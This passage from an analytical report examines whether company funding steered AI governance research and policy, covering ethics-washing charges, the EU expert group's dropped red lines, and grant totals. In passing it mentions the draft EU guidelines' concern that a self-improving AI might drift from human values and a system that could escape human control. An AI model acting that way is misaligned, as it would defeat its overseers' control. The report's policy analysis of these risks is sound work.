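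Counts of published papers also leave out research that companies withheld. Google DeepMind's output fell more steeply than any other institution's between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reports that it was holding work back for competitive reasons. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to be more open about interpretability than about some research on attacks, which could help people defeat safeguards. A topic may therefore have few papers because companies kept their work on it secret, rather than because they had little interest in it.

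Much policy writing never appears in journals. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations govern their use of AI, found that academic papers tended to stress principles and steps before deployment. "Grey literature", meaning reports and guidance published outside academic channels, more often dealt with controls and oversight after deployment. Grey literature comes from governments and charities as well as companies, so this is not a comparison of funders. But a count that relies heavily on academic databases will tend to miss the kind of document that focuses most on deployment.

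### Older counts

Several earlier counts cover the right years, but they are better for seeing what the whole field studied than for comparing employers. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of CSET searched a map that groups papers by how they cite one another. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns its objective instead of receiving a fixed one). They kept eight of 42 candidate groups, and those eight contained 15,197 papers. Some of the papers were about other things, and Toner and Acharya called the exercise exploratory.

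The robustness groups contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew very quickly from about 2017. Most of the papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a system, such as a stop sign with a small sticker that makes a car's software misread it. This research is useful for present products and perhaps for far more powerful systems, so even a perfect count of the papers would not show which of the two the researchers had in mind.

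The size of the AI safety field depends heavily on what counts as safety. *The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 30,000 AI safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022, with American universities and companies in the lead. It counts work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which many people would classify as ethics. By that definition, a researcher who moved from catastrophic risk to fairness would still be working on safety.

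The alignment community also published much of its work informally. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), which traced the field's rapid growth from 2012 to 2022, gathered newsletters, interview transcripts, wiki entries and 372 full-length manuscripts that were not on the usual preprint server. It also collected more than 28,000 shorter pieces from LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, though many were on other subjects. A search of an academic database will miss much of this writing and so understate how much people outside companies wrote about catastrophic risk.

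Fairness was prominent in research on AI ethics by the time ChatGPT appeared. Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, reviewed 164 papers from four conferences and found that governance, fairness and explainability received the most attention, while privacy, security and human flourishing received less. The reviewers, who worked at Nokia Bell Labs and IBM, recommended looking beyond governance and fairness to AI's unforeseen consequences. Companies trying to keep attention on fairness would be unlikely to recommend this. However, the review's method favoured deployment topics because it searched for phrases such as "responsible AI", which, the reviewers noted, Google, Microsoft and IBM use. A paper on the loss of human control might contain none of these phrases.

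These counts all show that technical safety research was growing fast well before 2023, and that fairness and explainability were established subjects by then. The two that cover company papers also show that alignment was a leading interest. Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm those of Delaney and colleagues and of Toner and Acharya. But neither of those two studies could confirm a turn away from bias, because Delaney and colleagues left bias out of their categories, and Toner and Acharya selected three technical subjects in advance.

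### From a difference to a cause

Even a perfect count of governance papers would not show that company money caused a difference in topics. Companies might hire people who already preferred alignment, or attract researchers who need very large models for their experiments, whatever their views on catastrophic risk. Laws can also affect what researchers study. Toner and Acharya found that European researchers came a close second to Americans in interpretability, and suggested that the EU's 2016 privacy law may have encouraged them by raising the prospect of a right to an explanation.

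Economists deal with this problem by looking for a sudden change that affected some people and not others. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed used the unexpected success in 2012 of neural networks trained on graphics chips, which made computing power much more important in AI research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI, which the change had affected much less, to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without it.

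Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer, and those between 301 and 500 published five fewer. This is evidence that large firms and top universities displaced lower-ranked universities. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the shift partly to unequal access to computing power, but they did not measure whether any researchers had moved from studying catastrophic risk to studying fairness.

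A similar comparison could test the steering claim. Suppose a company offers grants for AI policy research and has money for only some of the good applicants. The people who just won and the people who just missed out should be much alike. Readers who do not know who won could then sort both groups' papers from the years before and after the decision. With invented figures for the share of papers on catastrophic risk, the result might be:

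| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just won a grant | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Just missed | 30% | 25% | −5 points |

The second row shows how the field was changing anyway, so the estimated effect of the money is −12 − (−5) = −7 points. Looking only at the winners would have overstated the effect. The programme would have to accept proposals on a wide range of subjects, because one limited to fairness, as Amazon's with NSF was, attracts people who have already chosen that topic. Researchers would also need the names of unsuccessful applicants, which funders rarely publish.

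The nearest equivalent for salaries is to follow people who joined companies and compare them with similar colleagues who stayed at universities or institutes. The comparison would need to check whether the movers' research topics had begun to change before they left, since a new interest may have prompted the move. Individual careers, such as Dafoe's and Brundage's, suggest different answers and don't settle the question.

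Even this test would be weak, because the field was small before 2023. If 20 people had moved and each had written five papers before moving and five after, there would be 100 papers in each group. If the share on catastrophic risk fell from 30% to 20%, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if the subject of each paper were chosen independently. Papers by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

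## Whether company-backed ideas reached public policy

Publication counts do not show whether officials used any of the research. In 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame of MIT and Yochai Benkler of Harvard argued that company support was already distorting public debate about AI. Ochigame said it was shifting the debate from binding law to voluntary ethics. People worried about catastrophic risk complained instead that policymakers were ignoring the most dangerous systems.

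### The ethics-washing charge

Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group that Joichi Ito led at MIT's Media Lab, and left in August 2019 when Ito apologised for taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame argued roughly as follows:

1. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, pass moderate laws that require technical adjustments, or restrict or ban its use.
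2. Technology companies can live with voluntary principles and moderate laws, but bans threaten their profits.
3. Scandals in 2018 increased public demand for bans.
4. Companies responded by promoting ethical principles and tools for measuring bias, and by funding academics who worked on such things.
5. The academics' reputations made principles and adjustments look like a sufficient answer, so bans received less serious attention.

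Good evidence supports the first four steps. In 2018 reporters revealed that Google was supplying image-recognition software to the Pentagon and that Amazon was selling facial recognition to the police. The same year Microsoft and Google published principles or recommended practices, and Facebook and IBM announced tools for detecting bias. When San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition in 2019, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require measures such as tests for bias.

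Ochigame also had evidence that an employer had encouraged research on a particular subject. Cynthia Dwork, lead author of the 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded research on algorithmic fairness, said in an interview that discriminatory advertising had long been a personal concern. But Microsoft's managers had encouraged the work because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems".

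The evidence that company-backed ideas reached public policy comes mainly from a dispute inside the Partnership on AI. In November 2018, its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for California's Judicial Council, which was to help carry out a law replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of the scores. They thought the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could fix, and that MIT's membership made the Partnership's position look more legitimate. Ito agreed in private, writing that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

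The final statement acknowledged that many experts thought a court should never detain anyone on the basis of a score alone. By Ochigame's own account, none of the Partnership's major companies sold these scores, so they had little direct interest in defending them. California's voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum before it took effect, so the statement had little chance to affect it.

Some of the money at issue came from private fortunes rather than companies. Ito helped run a $27 million fund for AI ethics, based at MIT and Harvard, that Ochigame saw as central to the effort. Most of the fund's money came from Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and whose seat on Microsoft's board gave him a continuing interest in the industry. Omidyar also funded The Intercept, as the article disclosed.

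Benkler focused more on who frames the research. In a *Nature* essay excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), Benkler wrote that companies should contribute to debates about AI but should not keep their power to frame research on its social effects. Benkler wanted governments to fund independent research and make companies share enough data for others to hold them to account. Benkler was a director of the Berkman Klein Center, one of the two institutions that anchored Ito's fund, so the two critics did not entirely agree about which institutions were compromised.

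The Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?* reproduces the opening of the essay, which gives four examples: Amazon's programme with the National Science Foundation, Facebook's gift to Munich, an ethics board that Google dissolved about a week after forming it, and a complaint that industry had dominated the European Commission's ethics guidelines. The first three show that companies were active in AI ethics, but not that any government changed a rule as a result. The European guidelines are a better test because an official body asked for them and outsiders can compare the drafts.

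### Replies to the charge

Some people accused of ethics-washing partly agreed with the critics. In January 2019, Ochigame attended a meeting at which Ito and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, a founding co-chair of the Partnership, discussed how promoting AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort. Both said their original intentions had been better. If so, the Partnership went wrong over time and was not planned to deceive the public, but its effect on policy would be no less harmful.

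Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, explained how AI ethics research could suit the industry without anyone acting in bad faith. Researchers in the field come from many disciplines. A philosopher and a programmer can easily agree that fairness is good and build a model of it, but they find it much harder to agree on what fairness requires of a particular police force. They therefore produce many abstract models with little practical effect, which suits the industry. Estrada thought that the evidence supported the cynical explanation, bad faith, but also that industry support had made the field more productive.

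AI Now, which Ochigame lists among the institutes that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded, urged regulators in its 2019 report to ban emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives. This example counts against the idea that company money reliably bought support for voluntary measures, though it does not refute a claim about the field as a whole.

### Two different omissions

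Ochigame wanted governments to restrict or ban harmful uses of existing AI, while researchers concerned with catastrophic risk wanted governments to prepare for much more powerful systems. Both can be right about what a policy document left out. A set of voluntary principles on fairness and transparency, for example, doesn't ban facial recognition or limit the development of a system that could escape human control.

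Resistance to bans and inattention to catastrophic risk can also have a common cause. A company that prefers mild, voluntary rules for its current products might fund research only on those. But evidence that companies resisted bans would not show that they also drew attention away from catastrophic risk, since researchers and officials might have ignored that subject for their own reasons. Estrada considered it one of the field's achievements to have largely overcome its "early awkward obsession with superintelligence scenarios", a change that someone at the Future of Humanity Institute would have seen as neglect.

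The complaint about catastrophic risk, that companies kept superintelligence off the agenda, conflicts with one form of the "distraction argument", in which companies themselves promote talk of superintelligence. Companies could not have succeeded at both in the same place at the same time.

### The European Commission's expert group

In June 2018, the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. It asked them for voluntary ethics guidelines and then for recommendations on policy and investment. According to slides that one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), presented at the European Parliament, 23 members came from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted lobbying associations along with companies and found 26 industry members, half the group.

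Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting red lines for Europe, like those Access Now later called for. After several workshops, they proposed limits on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. A leaked early draft listed these as red lines, but the draft the group published for comment on 18 December 2018 called them "critical concerns", as Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* noted. The public consultation cannot explain the change of heading, because it began with the published draft.

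The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) acknowledged that members had not agreed on how serious the concerns about AI were. Its section on longer-term risks gave three examples: conscious machines, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The draft described these outcomes as improbable but potentially very harmful, and recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

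After more than 500 comments, the group presented its final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Two years later the Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act. The five subjects fared differently:

| Subject | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 | Proposed AI Act, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Strong concern unless law or core values clearly justify it | Still a listed concern | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
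| Covert AI | People must be able to know they are dealing with a machine | Still a listed concern | Legal duty to tell them |
| Scoring of citizens | A danger to freedom when done on a large scale by public authorities | Still a listed concern | Ban on certain harmful scoring by public authorities |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Still a listed concern | Military AI excluded |
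| Self-improving general AI | Improbable but possibly very harmful | Mentioned only in a footnote | No specific rule |

The final guidelines kept a general limit. Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator, pointed out that they describe some fundamental rights as absolute and say that developers should not proceed with a system in a given form if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off. The text was therefore stricter than Metzinger suggested when he complained that nothing in it was non-negotiable. But a company could still decide that its own product met this standard, which would have been much harder with a list of forbidden products.

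### Who removed what

Metzinger blamed industry for the loss of the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, he said the many industry representatives pressed to delete the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supported his account, saying industry members had been keen to play down AI's risks. She singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

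Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, but told Wired, in *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms*, that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry. She said Europe needed to avoid misuse of AI without stopping innovation. Industry members did not all take the same side, since Bergmann had helped draft the red lines while working for a company.

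*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the process. The group adopted documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the rest. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but all signed, including Metzinger.

The consensus rule protects members from having to accept a sentence they oppose, but it also lets a determined minority keep a sentence out. Suppose 40 of the 52 members want to forbid the scoring of citizens and 12 do not. The ban would easily pass a vote, but a group seeking consensus on a deadline would probably settle for a vaguer sentence that all 52 can accept. The group could vote if consensus failed, but a split vote would have weakened guidelines that companies were free to ignore. Industry therefore did not need a majority to remove the red lines.

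The same rule helped members who thought the long-term risks unrealistic, and this opposition did not come mainly from companies. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Floridi had recently agreed to join Google's short-lived ethics board, but the report gives no evidence that this influenced his view. According to Smuha, members argued about this subject more than any other and debated it until the last hour of the last meeting. She adds that opinions on the most controversial points, including general AI, often did not split by whether members came from companies, academia or civil society.

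The published guidelines kept a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, but they named general AI and superintelligence only in a footnote, which added that many people considered such examples unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely. The mathematician Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages for the guidelines, wrote that none of that work survived.

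In his slides, Metzinger criticised the guidelines for their missing red lines and listed general AI among the unsolved problems. In extracts from an op-ed published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he accused the guidelines of ignoring long-term risks, though he still thought them the best in the world on the subject. If the members' accounts are accurate, industry members probably did much to remove the red lines, while disagreement among experts, including academics, did more to remove the long-term risks.

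### Whether the guidelines delayed the law

Metzinger thought that companies used ethical debates to delay regulation. The strongest evidence for this in the European case is that the group stopped discussing possible laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta thought the pause suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

The pause seems to have caused a delay of only months. In June 2019 the group published policy recommendations, which Smuha cites as the main answer to the charge. In them, the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns and to consider mandatory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha also objected that critics were blaming the group for the Commission's instructions, which were to write voluntary guidelines,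 and that an expert group has no power to make law.

When the Commission set out its plans for legislation in a 2020 White Paper, Metzinger and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, praised the proposal to test AI products before they went on sale in Europe. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they objected that the proposal covered only sectors the Commission classed as high-risk, which could let dangerous products through in other sectors.

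In Europe, voluntary ethics guidelines came before binding law and did not replace it. The AI Act proposal included narrower bans on two of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to forbid. A stricter law might have come sooner without the guidelines, or the guidelines might have helped by giving officials a list of problems to legislate on. The charge that voluntary ethics replaced law fits the United States better, because Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of 2022.

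### A seat on a panel and a funded study

The European case is evidence about company influence, but only indirectly about company-funded research. A lobbyist on an expert group can argue against a red line without citing a paper, and industry would have held the same 26 seats even if no company had ever given a grant to a university.

To show that company-funded research affected the guidelines, a researcher would have to trace an idea from a funded paper into the text. The draft credits the term "explicability", one of its five ethical principles, to AI4People, a 2018 paper by Floridi and others. The researcher would still need to establish who paid for that paper, whether the money affected its contents, and whether the group would otherwise have chosen a different principle. That last point would be hard to show because explicability, which combines making a system understandable with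 making someone answerable for it, was already a common demand in AI ethics.

Company research is easier to trace in American military policy. In late 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended ethical principles for AI. According to Ochigame, the board cited ethics research groups at Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as academics whom the MIT and Harvard fund had sponsored. The Pentagon adopted principles based on the recommendations in February 2020. But Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired the board, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook sat on it. They could have promoted the same ideas without any research to cite.

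The board also departed from the research it cited. It avoided the word "fairness", the central concept in much company-backed ethics work, because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. Officials evidently adopted only the ideas they found useful, so a citation is a poor measure of influence.

### What policy experts said

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They were studying regulatory capture, in which an industry gets public rules to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten named influence through academia.

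The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The last fear resembles the charge that company money steered governance research, but concerns laws rather than papers.

Interviews are a good way to learn how influence might work, because people close to policymaking see meetings and drafts that leave no public record. If ten of them independently describe companies using academic research to affect policy, it is reasonable to think this happens. The interviews cannot establish how often it happens, or whether any law would have been different without it. Experts in a small field also read the same articles and talk to one another, so some of the ten may have been repeating a common belief. The other seven may also have thought academic influence important without mentioning it.

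The interviews also took place after the release of ChatGPT, when companies were lobbying on AI much more heavily than before. They are therefore better evidence about the politics of 2023 than about the years when the Partnership on AI and DeepMind's ethics unit did their early work.

### The turn to frontier AI in 2023

Catastrophic risk reached official agendas quickly in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm.

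Company researchers helped to write the case for such rules. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, dealt with "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, whose dangerous abilities could threaten public safety. The 24 authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, working with people from GovAI and other institutes. They argued that self-regulation would not be enough and that governments needed three things:

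- a process for setting safety standards;
- registration and reporting, so that officials know what developers are building;
- ways to make developers comply, which might include licences.

Several of the authors had worked on company-backed projects before. Miles Brundage had led OpenAI's 2020 report on checking developers' claims, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had chaired the Partnership on AI's board. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, had co-written the 2020 report. He and Haydn Belfield had also advised the European expert group on its draft guidelines on behalf of a centre that studies existential risk.

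These researchers produced detailed proposals on catastrophic risk within months of ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against the strongest version of the steering charge, that company money had drawn them permanently away from the subject. Some of the earlier company work was also useful preparation, since a reporting rule based on computing power requires the kind of measurement that the 2020 report had proposed. But donor-funded researchers were working on the same idea, so the companies should not get all the credit.

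Critics also saw a commercial motive in the new proposals. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) described executives from companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face as offering Congress industry-friendly interpretations of AI's risks. Ochigame had warned in 2019 that large firms might prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford specialist compliance staff and smaller rivals cannot. Large firms might favour licences for the same reason. By 2025, Yew and Judge were arguing in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies used "AI safety" against regulatory oversight. On this view, company influence had helped to put catastrophic risk on the agenda.

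Companies may still have steered policy research in a weaker sense, by affecting when proposals appeared. OpenAI's researchers had discussed legal penalties in 2019, but company teams did not publish a detailed case for licensing until governments were already interested. They might have published it earlier if they had worked at an institute with no products to sell, and officials might then have had more time to prepare.

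The independent institutes GovAI, CSET and the Future of Humanity Institute had donors who wanted work on transformative AI, and their staff could publish it without any company's permission. But even they did not get catastrophic risk onto the main government agendas before 2023, which makes it less likely that company influence kept it off. Most officials probably thought the subject was too speculative to act on, as the majority of the European expert group seems to have done, until ChatGPT and its successors made very capable AI easier to imagine.

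## How much of the gap company money filled

GovAI and CSET were the best-known institutes whose donors wanted work on transformative AI, but by the end of 2022 Open Philanthropy had promised CSET more than 30 times as much money as GovAI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $55 million to launch CSET and two further grants in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000 in May 2020, expecting it to fund visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. It later added about $2.5 million over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. The EA Forum entry on GovAI lists smaller sums from two other donors.

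| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | January 2019 |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | $450,000 | May 2020 |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | January 2021 |
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million over three years | August 2021 |
| Georgetown, for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy | Open Philanthropy | $246,564 and $239,061 | December 2021 and 2022 |
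| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | $2,537,600 over two years | By July 2022 |
| GovAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $600,000 in total | By July 2022 |
| GovAI | Effective Altruism Funds | Over $170,000 in total | By July 2022 |

These are some of the best-documented grants. Open Philanthropy alone had made about 22 grants almost entirely for governance by late 2020.

CSET's three grants, all from one donor, total $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that its total funding had passed $100 million. But the money was meant to last beyond 2022. If CSET spent the two long grants evenly and had used up the $8 million grant, it had spent about $70 million by the end of that year.

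It is harder to say how much of this paid for work on transformative AI. CSET advised the American government on security and new technology, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the August 2021 grant as supporting its work on security and AI, which covers a lot of research with no direct bearing on catastrophic risk. If a tenth of the $70 million went to transformative AI, CSET spent $7 million on it, more than twice what Open Philanthropy had promised GovAI. If half did, the figure is $35 million. Estimates of the size of the independent effort therefore vary several times over depending on how much of CSET's work is counted.

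Companies published much less about what they spent:

| Source of the money | What it paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | The Partnership on AI, 2017–2022 | At most about $40 million |
| Amazon | Research on fairness, with NSF | Up to $10 million over three years |
| Facebook | The Munich ethics institute | $7.5 million over five years |
| Google | Grants to outside researchers on all subjects, over about 15 years | More than 6,500 grants, total unknown |
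| DeepMind | Ethics & Society's grants to outsiders | Unknown |
| DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Their own policy researchers | Unknown |

A total for either table would mean little. The company figures include an upper limit and a pledge that Amazon may not have met in full, and they cover different years. Company money also went mostly to responsible deployment, which had independent donors too. For scale, the evaluators Etulain, Barry and Horváth found that the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MIT and Harvard fund that Ochigame criticised, awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022.

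The missing figure for in-house teams could be the most important one. A company that employed ten policy researchers at $400,000 each in salary, benefits and office space would spend $4 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy had given GovAI in total by July 2022. The $400,000 figure is invented, but it doesn't have to be exact for the comparison to hold.

### From dollars to researchers

A large budget can fill little of the gap if most of it pays for other work. The Partnership on AI spent about $24 million from 2019 to 2021 and ran roughly 20 projects in that time. If that spending had been split evenly among the projects, its workshop and white paper on publishing risky research would have cost $2.4 million together, about the size of GovAI's two-year grant.

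Salaries also affect how much of the gap company money filled. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year at a company and $100,000 at an institute, the company has to spend four times as much to employ the same number of people. Some of the people it employs would have studied the same subject anyway.

Funding and staff numbers are also a poor guide to what research achieves. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a report on Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for in 1991. The researchers briefed two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and helped draft the law the senators then introduced. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads, though donors cannot plan on results like that.

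Counting people is still better than counting dollars. The number of researchers that company money adds to work on transformative AI is:

net addition = *C* × *s* × (1 − *d*) − *p*

- *C* is the number of governance researchers whom companies pay.
- *s* is the share of them working on transformative AI.
- *d* is the share of that group who would have done the same work without company money.
- *p* is the number of people whom company money draws away from the subject.

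The number of researchers companies fund can be much larger than the number they add to work on transformative AI. Suppose companies pay 50 researchers, and ten of them, a fifth, work on transformative AI. If half of those ten would have done the work anyway, company money has added five. If it has also drawn three people away from the subject, the net addition is 50 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) − 3 = 2.

The net addition turns negative when *p* is larger than *C* × *s* × (1 − *d*). In the example, it would reach zero if any one of the terms changed as follows and the others stayed the same:

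| Term | In the example | Net addition is zero at |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | 50 | 30 |
| *s* | 20% | 12% |
| *d* | 50% | 70% |
| *p* | 3 | 5 |

Hiring more people doesn't help if they work on other things. If companies doubled *C* to 100 by hiring only fairness researchers, *s* would fall to 10% and the net addition would still be two.

Full-time equivalents are the best unit to count, because people often split their time. For example, a researcher might leave a full-time job on transformative AI at an institute for a company job that is 60% the same work and 40% advice on product rules. Then *C* is 1, *s* is 0.6, *d* is 1 and *p* is 0.4, and research on transformative AI has lost 0.4 of a full-time researcher.

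That calculation leaves out replacements. If the institute fills the empty post with someone who would otherwise have left the field, the subject has 1.6 researchers instead of one. Whether a move to a company helps or hurts therefore depends on whether institutes were short of money or of suitable people. Where they had money but could not find suitable people, as Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's grants partly suggests, the post might have stayed empty.

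### Where company researchers came from

At the end of 2016, companies employed hardly anyone to work on risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time technical safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain, then a separate Google laboratory, between 0.5 and 1.5. These were not governance researchers. The only large centre for AI strategy was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, from which companies later hired some of their best-known policy staff.

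People moved between the institutes, the companies and the donors. Brundage went from the institute to OpenAI, and Dafoe from GovAI to DeepMind. Toby Shevlane, who was about to join GovAI as a research fellow when it relaunched, was later first author of the paper on dangerous abilities that Dafoe's group at DeepMind helped to write. At least two of GovAI's 18 affiliates at the relaunch, Brundage and William Isaac, had worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and been an affiliate of the Oxford centre before helping to found CSET.

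Dafoe's move to DeepMind is the best-documented case. As GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains, Oxford would not let him hold posts at both DeepMind and the university. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so it left the university. It had already considered becoming a nonprofit, which would mean less administration, and most of its members worked elsewhere.

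The centre did not shrink after Dafoe moved to DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel became acting director, with eight other core staff and Dafoe as president. GovAI advertised for a chief of staff and research fellows, and planned its first conference. Garfinkel was already studying AI governance at Oxford, so his promotion added nobody to the field. Anyone new who made up for Dafoe's departure would have joined at a more junior level, and Open Philanthropy's $2.5 million would have helped to pay them. On this evidence, DeepMind's hiring of Dafoe probably did little harm to AI governance research and may have added to it.

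The value of *d* depends on the project as well as the person. Brundage could have written about competition between AI developers at Oxford, but he couldn't have run the staged release of GPT-2 there or studied how customers misused GPT-3. Company money added more when it paid for work that needed a company's models. Most of that work was about systems in use, though OpenAI meant the release of GPT-2 partly as practice for more dangerous models.

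Joint papers, by contrast, can lead to overstating how much company money contributed. Independent donors paid some of the people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 report on checking developers' claims, so crediting the whole report to company money would count donor-funded work as company-funded.

There are too few documented moves to estimate *p*. The people who left the subject are the hardest to trace, because someone who gives up research to run product policy stops publishing. By 2022, OpenAI's researchers were writing more about misuse by customers, so some of their time had probably shifted to that topic.

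By a rough guess, about 60 people worked on AI governance for long-run reasons in early 2022, including company staff. Suppose 20 of them worked at companies, and companies had also drawn three people away. If half of the 20 would have done the work anyway, the net addition was seven. If 80% would have, it was one. Company money therefore probably added a handful of researchers, since an addition of dozens is unlikely in a field that small. A small loss is also possible.

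### A donor that paid a developer

Comparisons like these sometimes leave out Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI because the money went to an AI lab instead of coming from one. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organisation's safety and governance work with another director.

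OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader $30 million grant for general support. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was technical research to advance AI, so the grant does not belong in a table of governance grants, although part of it may have paid for governance research. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to push for intensive analysis of future policy problems, as well as for work on alignment.

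Open Philanthropy cared more about its partnership with OpenAI than about the extra work its money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also noted that OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere, so by its own account it was not filling a shortage of money there.

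The foundation expected involvement with a leading developer to increase research outside the company as well, by making safety work look more legitimate and improving career prospects for researchers who wanted to do it. If so, *p* could be negative, because company jobs would draw people into the subject. With *p* at −3 in the earlier example, the net addition would be eight instead of two. The effect is plausible, since a student is more likely to enter a field that has jobs, but nobody has measured it.

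Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that the grant gave OpenAI a respected funder's endorsement and that the two organisations were validating each other. Personal ties made such criticism more likely. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky also shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

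The $30 million was ten times what Open Philanthropy had given GovAI by July 2022. The grant probably did not leave GovAI short of money, because the foundation's spending depended more on finding good projects than on the size of its budget. The payments were due to run until about 2020, after OpenAI had begun to take outside investment, so donors and investors were probably supporting its policy team at the same time, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

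### Whether donors held back

Company money could have reduced independent funding. Many donors look for neglected subjects, and a subject looks less neglected when large companies are spending freely on it. Karnofsky announced in 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, and he gave its neglect as one of three reasons.

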